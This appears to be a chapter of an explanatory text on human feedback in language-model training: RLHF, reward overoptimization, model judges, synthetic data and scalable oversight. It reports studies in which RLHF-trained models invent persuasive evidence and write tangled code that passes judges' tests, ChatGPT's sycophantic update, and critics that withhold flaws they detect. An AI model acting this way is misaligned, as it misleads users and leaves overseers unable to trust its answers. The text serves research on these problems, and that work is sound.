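*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around fifteen minutes to read.

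In the second task, a coding model of the same size wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could write their own tests and run the program. In both tasks, people earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had been through RLHF.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and the other on people's judgements of arguments on this kind of task. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had found that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests.

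RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the judges' verdicts a lot:

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
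| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues measured on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training with the task-specific reward model, the judges were wrong on these problems more than half the time. They were still trying, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

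Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The coding model's incorrect programs became more tangled, so the student judges had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test that the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The one written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear organisation made the mistake easy for judges to find.

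A model can learn to do this without any intention to deceive, because training only makes accepted answers more likely, and some accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers half of a set of hard questions correctly, and half of its wrong answers are plausible while the other half are clumsy. A judge accepts 80% of the correct answers, 70% of the plausible wrong ones and 30% of the clumsy ones, which comes to 65% overall. If the model can't find more correct answers, it can still get more reward by making its clumsy answers plausible. Once all its wrong answers are plausible, the judge accepts 75% of its answers and her false-positive rate has risen from 50% to 70%, but the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

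### A dispute about the experiment

After examining the code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the setup probably caused much of this effect. The human judges could consult the passage, but neither reward model was given it, so the reward models could only guess from the argument whether an answer was correct. The model being trained received only the opening of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of these openings didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

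They then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the gain. However, reward didn't rise while accuracy fell, as it had originally. This suggests that the original pattern also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

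This is a serious objection to treating Wen and colleagues' figures as typical of RLHF, but it's less damaging to the idea behind them. Wen and colleagues told their critics that they deliberately limited the information because real judges often lack the time to check an answer against a long source. Their paper doesn't mention that choice, but many annotators do work that way. Together, the two sets of results suggest that models learn to persuade when the reward can't depend on the facts, and may learn to be accurate when it can.

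Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human judging, so the programming result is still unresolved. In the programming experiment, the training cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

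In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

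The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It does show that users can approve of an answer that fails the developer's own standards. Paid annotators usually lack the stake that users have in the answer. For example, an annotator has no reason to want to hear that a user's business plan is brilliant.

### Confident wording

Tone can still sway annotators. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate answers for overall quality and another check the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

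The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed some errors overall, but more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious answers were often shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

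Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. That alone doesn't show bias, because a writer who knows the subject has good reason to sound confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence of bias, though the researchers acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased themselves.

Hosking and colleagues tested several models, including the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which Meta's annotators had helped to train. At the same quality rating, its answers were more assertive than those of the other models. The researchers suggest that some of its apparent quality came from its tone. They call this evidence preliminary, and preference training was not the only difference between Llama 2-Chat and the other models. If they are right, some of the improvement that Meta's team saw in its human evaluations may have come from the model sounding more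 assertive.

### Pushing a reward model too far

A preference for confidence may do little harm at first, when the more confident answers are also often the better ones, but the harm can grow as training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It made 100,000 choices between answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to measure the true quality of the language model's answers.

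They also measured how far the language model had moved from where it started, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become, taken over the answers the new model gives. For choosing the best of $n$ answers, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best of 16 answers is therefore 1.84 nats from the starting model (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If $d$ is the square root of this distance, the true score followed

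$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the second formula is for reinforcement learning. $\alpha$ reflects how much the model gains at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's mistakes cancel the gain. The small reward model's own score kept rising while the true score peaked and fell. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the first formula gives:

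| Answers to choose from | Distance in nats | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. Among those answers, patterns the model learned, such as scoring longer answers higher, no longer pick out the better ones. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall, because in the earlier example of sixteen answers and an imperfect judge, such error slowed the improvement but never reversed it.

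Several remedies helped less than one might hope. Meta's team penalised Llama 2-Chat for moving too far from its starting point, but Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits models trained directly on preferences, when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments.

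Collecting new comparisons as the model changes looks more promising. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a final score higher by $\beta d \log k$. This assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. The predicted gain is another reason for Meta's weekly batches.

More comparisons also help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that any method can get from $M$ comparisons. They assume that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain over the starting model is then at most

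$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted distance in nats. The part with $M$ has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and say nothing about the quality of any others, so the most they can do is identify the best of those. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would raise this limit only from 4.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

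In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The limit also holds when preferences are noisy, and a method can come close to it with enough comparisons. But this result covers only random noise, and more comparisons can't remove an error that annotators share, such as a preference for confident answers.

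These experiments can't detect that kind of mistake, because they define true quality as whatever the large reward model prefers. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They give an example from the research that taught a simulated robot to do backflips, in which another robot was supposed to grasp a ball but learned from people's feedback only to look as if it were grasping it. A reward model that predicted those people's choices perfectly would have rewarded the same trick. A chatbot can therefore go wrong by exploiting people's mistakes in judging answers, as well as the reward model's mistakes in predicting what people prefer.

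### Do model judges solve the problem?

A model can read a 5,000-token passage in seconds and doesn't get tired, so it might avoid some of the errors that people make under time pressure. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a model can replace annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 examples.

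The test leaves out each annotator in turn and asks who agrees better with the remaining annotators, that person or the model. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of examples on which the model does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which annotator $j$ does at least as well as the model. The model beats annotator $j$ if the data show with statistical confidence that

$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

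where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. Because of the allowance, it can pass while agreeing with the group slightly less well than a person would.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models Calderon and colleagues tested passed with at least one way of prompting it. This is good evidence that a model can often stand in for one more annotator. It doesn't show that the model's judgements are right, because the test measures them against the other annotators' answers, and a model that catches an error they all miss will score lower. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version that compares the model with a single expert, which would help if the expert had time to check.

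Models may have biases too. Training a model as an assistant makes its stories more alike, so it might also prefer predictable stories when it judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models through their training. Each version wrote stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

The models' stories became more predictable with training, but their judgements of which story was better hardly shifted towards predictable ones. By the best estimates, no trained version's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. The test used only ten writing prompts, so the true growth could be as much as about five points for the pairs that differed most.

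As a basic check, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words were in random order. Every version usually chose the real story when asked which was "better". When asked which was "more creative", all five trained versions failed the check, and one of them chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. The untrained versions had passed. No version reliably identified stories written for a different prompt. Even when asked which story was better, they chose the one that fitted the prompt only 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

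These models are small, and large developers use much stronger judges, which may not fail in the same ways. But the scrambled stories show why people should test a judge on cases with an obvious right answer before trusting it on harder ones. Even a far better judge can't confirm a fact it doesn't know and can't look up.

### Where comparisons remain informative

Comparisons are still useful, because training on a judge's choices pushes the model away from errors she can see, even if she could never have produced the work herself. People could see whether the simulated robot had landed its backflip, for example, and the graders for GDPval could see ignored instructions and bad formatting.

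When an error takes some effort to find, whether a judge finds it depends on how much of the answer her checks cover. The students who judged programs could run them, but they used only a few simple tests, which resembled the ones the model had learned to pass. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for programs that passed all the official tests, about 34 per problem, its programs were correct more often and their remaining errors misled people much less. A check that works on ordinary programs may therefore be inadequate for programs from a model trained to pass it.

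Annotators don't have time to find some errors. In the question-answering task, three to five people with no time limit established the correct answers. After the model was trained using RLHF with the general reward model, readers who had three minutes accepted 70% of its wrong answers. Developers could check their own data for this problem by having experts with ample time redo a sample of comparisons and counting how often the preferred answer changes. If it changes often, the annotators' choices are mostly training the model to write answers that look right in the time annotators have.

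## What are human-written answers still good for?

If people can recognise better answers than they can write, it makes sense to pay them for comparisons, as Meta did. But that argument concerns only demonstrations, and people write much else that goes into a model. For the poem about the first ten elements, this could include:

- Pretraining text: the verse, chemistry lessons and everything else that the model read before any annotator started work.
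- Demonstrations: an annotator's own poem.
- Prompts: the request for a poem with a line for each element.
- Edits: changes to the model's own poem, such as giving oxygen its own line.
- Critiques: a note that the poem skips boron, which leaves the fixing to the model.
- Rubrics: criteria such as ten lines, the right order and a regular rhyme.

The ceiling that Meta's team described doesn't apply equally to all of these. Critiques and rubrics depend mainly on judgement, and the team thought annotators could judge answers better than they could write them. Prompts don't limit the model in this way either, because it learns to respond to them rather than imitate them.

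### Two answers to the same question

To compare human and model demonstrations, researchers can train copies of one model on the same questions with answers from different sources. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, used five datasets that come with worked human answers. They had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions, then fine-tuned smaller models on each set of answers. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model then got this share of new questions right:

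| Task | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| Contest algebra | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| Everyday reasoning | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.3% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 27.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% |

With Llama 2-Chat as the learner, human answers came last on four of the five tasks, by smaller margins.

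Training on the human solutions improved Mistral's maths very little. It already scored 41.3% on the school problems and 18.5% on the algebra before this training. The human solutions were the datasets' reference answers, so they were presumably correct nearly every time, and GPT-4's solutions must have had some advantage other than correctness.

Length doesn't explain it. GPT-4's algebra solutions were about twice as long as the human ones, but when the researchers asked it for still longer, step-by-step solutions, Mistral's score fell from 30.2% to 23.9%.

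Ren and colleagues think model-written answers make better training data partly because they are more familiar to the model being trained. They measured each answer's perplexity (how unexpected its text was) for the model about to be trained on it, and answers by GPT-4 and Claude scored much lower than human ones. Models write alike, perhaps because they learned from similar pretraining text. Training on a human solution therefore shifts the model towards an unfamiliar way of writing as well as teaching it the maths, which training on another model's solution largely avoids.

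To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase its own solutions and sorted the versions by perplexity. Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra and 60.0% on school maths when trained on the more familiar, lower-perplexity wording, and 23.1% and 54.7% when trained on the less familiar wording. The less familiar wording removed about three quarters of GPT-4's advantage over people in algebra, but only a third in school maths. Awkward paraphrases may also explain the maths less clearly, so even these shares could overstate the effect of familiarity.

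In another experiment, Mistral rewrote the human solutions in its own words. The researchers discarded about a quarter of its rewritten school maths solutions because they failed an automatic check. Training on the rest still raised the score from 43.4% to 51.0%. No stronger model was involved, so the gain came from rewording the same human solutions.

Human-written answers can still be better training data when a model's own reasoning is poor, even though its own wording is more familiar to it. On the everyday questions, Mistral scored 68.0% after training on human answers and 58.6% after training on its own answers that had reached the right choice. Many of its answers had reached that choice for poor reasons, and checking only the final choice didn't filter them out.

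The most successful compromise had GPT-4 correct only the mistakes in answers written by the model being trained. On algebra and HumanEval, Mistral learned slightly more from these corrected answers than from answers GPT-4 wrote from scratch. GPT-4 made the corrections here, but the result suggests that a person may also teach a model more by correcting its draft than by writing a new answer.

Whether human or model answers rank higher also depends on the task and the experiment. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) again reports a large advantage for GPT-4's answers in school maths. On MBPP, though, a Mistral model scored 37.0% when trained on human programs, compared with 34.7% when trained on GPT-4's and 40.3% when trained on Claude's.

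In robotics, human demonstrations can be far better training data than automatically generated ones. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) compares human demonstrations with an automatic controller's successful attempts, matched for number and starting positions. A robot model succeeded 97.7% of the time after learning from people and 56.7% after learning from the controller. On the tasks where the researchers tried it, limiting the controller to human speeds closed only a small part of the gap.

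Comparisons like these measure how much a particular model learns from a set of answers. Ren and colleagues' result is a good reason to use model-written solutions for training, but it's weak evidence that people's solutions are worse.

### When more examples stop helping

Even when demonstrations improve a model, adding more can stop helping. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated long pieces of writing on three benchmarks, with strong models as graders. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 12,000 examples raised its average score from 69.9 to 82.2, while using 24,000 examples gave a score of 82.0.

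The researchers then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning. Four stronger models had answered each writing prompt, and a judge model had ranked their answers. Another judge compared the fine-tuned model's answer with one of these, starting with one of similar quality. The fine-tuned model earned a point for a win and half a point for a tie. After each win, the next comparison for that prompt used a slightly better answer.

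This raised the average to 84.5. Fine-tuning on the strong models' answers instead left it at 82.0, so those answers were useful for comparison but not for imitation. Similarly, further imitation left Llama 3.1 at about 84, while reinforcement learning raised it to 87.3. People who compared a sample of the answers also preferred those from the models trained with reinforcement learning.

The gradual increase in difficulty seems to have mattered. When Qwen always had to beat the best available answer, its score on one benchmark fell below its starting point, probably because it won too rarely to learn much.

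This supports Meta's view that feedback can keep improving a model after imitation has stopped helping. It gives little evidence about whether human-written examples limit a model, because the original examples came from a stronger model. Those examples may not have caused the plateau at 82. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached 86.0 through the same kind of fine-tuning, so the smaller model's limited ability to learn probably explains some of the plateau.

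### What developers pay people to write

By 2024, large developers were using models to write most of their example answers and buying mainly preferences from people. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, described this as the new standard recipe, based on reports from Meta, Nvidia and Apple. Scialom, who by then led alignment work on Llama 3, said he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences. Apple replaced human-written answers with model-written ones in some areas.

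For Llama 3, Meta also let annotators edit the answer they preferred. The edited answer can serve both as a demonstration and as the preferred answer in a comparison with the original. It also keeps most of the model's own wording. But an edit only helps if it improves the answer, and in HealthBench, physicians who edited recent models' replies did not improve them.

Lambert writes in his textbook that, apart from collecting preferences, developers now use people mostly to write prompts and to work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the same subject, he says synthetic data (data that a model has at least partly produced) has "largely won" as the source of example answers. He considers the evidence on preferences mixed, and thinks evaluation must still be based on human judgement.

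AI companies keep much of their current practice secret. According to Lambert's textbook, no open model as of 2026 came with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how they balance human and AI preferences. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many answers in a new model's training data were written by people, or how heavily people edited the rest. Lambert has bought such data and talks to people at the companies, but he is one observer, and some of what he reports is rumour.

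### Prompts outlast answers

The demand for prompts makes sense, because human prompts remain useful after their original answers are out of date. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, took about 454,000 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on some of these messages and the best of the chatbots' original answers, mostly from 2023. It scored 4.15 out of 10 on an 80-conversation test graded by GPT-4. Training on a much newer model's answers to the same messages raised the score to 6.82.

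They also compared these messages with requests that models had made up. The same model answered both sets, and each comparison used equal numbers of examples:

| Model that wrote the answers | Examples | Model-written prompts | Human-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

This is fairly direct evidence that people's requests are worth having even when their answers aren't. Model-written requests tend to be predictable to models, while real users paste in half-finished code, leave out context or want something odd. However, one of the four models that Ma and colleagues trained did better overall with model-written prompts, perhaps because that dataset contained longer conversations.

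### What a budget buys

Price has been another reason to replace people. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30 and a synthetic comparison of helpfulness cost about one cent, so $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three models on each kind of data, first to imitate the preferred answers and then directly on the preferences.

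Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000, but most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the scores levelled off or fell. The best human data kept helping as spending rose, and at $13,000 it overtook synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models, though it never caught up on summaries.

A small amount of human data could even make a model worse. One model's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and took about 6,000 comparisons to recover. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset damages the model's existing skills before the model can learn better ones.

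These results may somewhat overstate the advantage of synthetic data, because one model labelled that data and another graded the final answers. If both models favour the same kinds of answers, that explains part of the advantage. The researchers checked the grader's choices against their own on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. This makes a large bias less likely but can't rule out a small one.

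The study helps explain why small teams give up human preferences while large companies keep buying them. It also found that simply mixing the two kinds of data rarely beat the better one alone. But mixing can work if developers weight each example carefully. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) estimated how increasing each training example's weight would change a reward model's accuracy on a small set of trusted comparisons, then adjusted the weights accordingly. The resulting mixture of human and AI preferences beat either source alone.

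In one version, the trusted set had 3,000 expert comparisons, while the training data had more than 150,000 ordinary ones. So a few thousand good human judgements can guide the use of a much larger and cheaper collection.

### A reference from outside

A human-written answer can also help a model judge evaluate other answers, even when it's no better than they are. *HREF* (2024) tested this by showing model judges a reference answer while they compared two models' answers. The judges agreed more with people when the reference was written by a human than when it was written by GPT-4-Turbo.

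The human answer worked less well when judges had to say whether a model's answer beat it, probably because they favoured the familiar style of model writing. Simpler measures of similarity did better with GPT-4-Turbo's references than with human ones, because models' answers resemble each other. A human reference seems to be useful because it may include a point that both models missed and that a third model would probably miss too.

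This requires only that people and models make different mistakes, not that every human answer be correct. The vote among chess players worked for the same reason.

### Facts, values and rare styles

Some answers depend on knowledge that only a person has. For example, a nurse may have worked out why a ward's new pumps keep raising false alarms and told nobody. Sampling and ranking a model's answers might produce the same explanation as a guess, but someone who knew the ward would have to confirm it.

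Ma and colleagues found a version of this problem in Japanese. They translated the human messages, had models answer them in Japanese, and fine-tuned other models on the result. The fine-tuned models followed Japanese instructions well but remained weak on questions about Japanese culture. Training had taught them how to answer but had not supplied the missing knowledge. Answers by Japanese writers might have supplied some of it, although a few hundred thousand answers can cover only a little of what people in a country know.

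On questions of value, people's opinions are part of what makes an answer right. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) describes an attempt to make models' decisions more like people's in situations such as customer service, where following a rule to the letter can be unreasonable. The researchers fine-tuned models on 303 human responses, some as a bare yes or no and some with the person's explanation, which averaged 18 words. A more eloquent model could improve the explanations, but its own view of when to bend a rule can't replace evidence of what people think.

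Human text also helps with style. The copies of GPT-4o that impressed trained writers had learned from acclaimed authors' books, and DeepSeek used a few thousand conversational examples to make its reasoning model's output readable. In both cases, people supplied a style that further training on right answers or average preferences would probably not have produced.

### Models of people

For some purposes, a model has to share people's limits. A simulated patient for training psychiatrists should hesitate and contradict herself as real patients do, and a simulated pupil should make the mistakes that real pupils make.

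*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict people's behaviour. The researchers collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. In one experiment, people decided whether compounds such as "bloodshed" and "westscheme" were English words. One participant rejected "seaplane". To predict people's answers well, a model has to assign some probability to mistakes like this, even when it can identify the word correctly.

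The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to people's actual responses. Post-training, which covers all the training that comes after pretraining, nearly always made the predictions worse:

| Kind of post-training | Average loss of human-likeness, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Handling images | 0.07 |

These effects are small but very consistent. They also grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the pretrained models became better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues argue that the effects can't be explained only by trained models giving the same answer too reliably, because those models' most likely answers also matched people's responses less often.

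The experiments measured choices, so the result doesn't show that the models' prose became less human. It also doesn't show that the models became worse assistants, since someone who asks whether "seaplane" is a word wants the right answer rather than a humanlike one.

More training can also make a model more like people. Centaur, a model that researchers fine-tuned on people's responses in earlier experiments, predicted people's responses better on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. When the aim is to resemble people, their responses are the standard for success, so learning from them can't hold a model below that standard.

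### Training on model output again and again

Another worry about replacing human text with model text is that each model, trained on the previous one's output, may lose a little variety, which researchers call model collapse. In the lecture, Lambert attributes this warning to 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues and says that the rarest material disappears first.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is written in an unusual style, and each new model learns only from 2,000 answers by the previous one. The chance that the first sample contains no answer in that style is

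$$(1 - 0.001)^{2000} \approx 0.14$$

If the unusual style disappears from the sample, it can't come back, because the model learns only what the sample contains. If it survives, its share will have drifted up or down by chance, and it could still disappear from the next sample. After enough rounds, chance alone will leave a single style, and the probability that it's the unusual one is one in 1,000.

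Including some of the original human answers in every training set keeps the unusual style from disappearing from the data. If those answers make up half of each set, and one in 1,000 of them has the style, its share never falls below one in 2,000. The model may still underuse the style, but it has another chance to learn it in each round.

Lambert calls model collapse an outdated worry. He says developers avoid it by mixing in real data, learning from several models, removing duplicates and filtering out bad answers. In his newsletter in 2024, he went further and argued that collapse happens only in contrived setups where researchers throw the original data away.

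He's probably right about the dramatic version, because most developers keep their old data, and choosing the best answers adds information that plain copying lacks. But a milder version does happen. Llama 2-Chat got worse at rhyming until Meta's team brought back answers from earlier rounds. Models had written those answers too, so keeping old data can matter as much as having human data. The Olmo model that learned from only two other models also lost much of its variety during fine-tuning.

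A filter that removes bad answers will often remove unusual ones as well, and the archive of human writing only helps if developers keep its unusual parts.

### When annotators use AI

All of this assumes that "human-written" data comes from people. Annotators often work unsupervised for a fixed fee, and they can get a presentable answer from a chatbot in seconds. Veselovsky and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023 with a study of crowd workers who used language models for their writing tasks.

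Comparisons can be corrupted too. Driss and colleagues worked with data from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) that included 10,000 entries the site had flagged as coming from bots or from people trying to distort the results. This figure doesn't measure the share of all votes that are fake, because it counts only those that Arena caught and released.

Contamination can hide a model's lead over people. Suppose a model beats genuine human answers 60% of the time, but 40% of the supposedly human answers come from a chatbot of equal quality. The model will win half of those comparisons, and its measured win rate will be

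$$0.6 \times 0.60 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.56$$

If the annotators' chatbot is better than the model being tested, the measured rate could fall below 50%, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that people still write better answers.

The effect on training is harder to notice. A developer who pays for human demonstrations and gets a chatbot's answers may see benchmark scores go up, because the text resembles what the learner already produces. Annotators may also seem more consistent, since several of them used the same chatbot. But they will share errors with each other and with the chatbot, so neither a vote among annotators nor a human reference will catch those errors.

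How much it matters that an annotator used a chatbot depends on what the developer was paying for. If the nurse has a chatbot tidy her explanation of the false alarms, the explanation still contains her discovery. But if an annotator asks a chatbot whether to make an exception to a rule and submits its answer as her own, the developer learns nothing about what people think. A developer who wants a reference answer or a measure of human ability needs evidence of how the person worked, such as a supervised session or a record of her drafts, because the developer can no longer tell from the finished text whether she wrote it.

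## How can people supervise answers they could not have written?

How much a person can add to a model's training depends on what she can do with a task on her own. There are three possibilities:

- She can write a good answer and recognise one. Most annotators can write a polite email turning down an invitation, and can tell whether a model's version will do.
- She can recognise a good answer but couldn't write it. The simulated robot's backflip was a task of this kind.
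- She can do neither without help. Hardly anyone can write a thousand-page mathematical proof or tell whether one is correct.

Meta's claim about annotation concerns answers that people can recognise as good but can't write. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise work they can't reliably judge on their own.

Which answers people can judge depends on their time and tools, so it can help to give them more time, a program that checks the answer, or another model that points out its faults.

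### Testing a method when nobody knows the answer

People cannot tell whether a method for judging answers works if they don't know which answers are right. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a basic difficulty for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes a way to test supervision methods, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then use the method to try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help. The experts check the results afterwards, and if the answers are poor, the researchers change the method and try again.

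Bowman and colleagues tried this on two sets of hard questions with a very simple method, in which people chatted with an unreliable model before answering. The participants did better than the model alone and better than they had unaided. The researchers call this a proof of concept.

Sandwiching is useful for finding methods that fail, but success is harder to interpret. A method that lets laypeople reach a doctor's conclusions might not help doctors supervise a model that knows more medicine than any of them.

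### Critiques

It can take hours to find a mistake in a long program but only a minute to confirm one that somebody has pointed out. Several teams have therefore trained models to write critiques, which a person reads before judging an answer.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used a model to critique summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The critiques also helped people find flaws that others had planted to mislead readers.

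Saunders and colleagues then asked whether a model's critiques reveal all the problems it can detect. They compared three quantities:

- G, the average quality of the model's answers.
- D, the quality of the answer it picks from several when it scores each one for flaws.
- C, the quality of the answer picked from several by how severe the model's critiques of them are.

The difference between D and G is a form of the generation–verification gap. If D is higher than C, the model can detect problems that it doesn't put into words, and a person who relies on its critiques won't learn of them. Saunders and colleagues found signs of this even in large models. On some simple tasks C was higher than D, partly because people had checked that the critiques were valid.

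In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it in someone else's work. The researchers therefore knew of at least one bug in each program and could check whether a critique mentioned it.

On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than the reviewers did, but it reported some that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

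Researchers can test a critic by planting bugs and checking whether it finds them, without trusting anyone's preferences. But people choose these bugs, so they are the kind that people think of. A model rewarded in training for getting past a critic may make different mistakes.

Critiques could become more or less useful as models get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, citing Saunders and colleagues, that larger models write better critiques but also answers that are harder to criticise. In 2022, on most of the tasks tested, models were getting better at critiquing faster than their answers were getting harder to criticise. That is encouraging, but those models were much weaker than today's.

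### Debate

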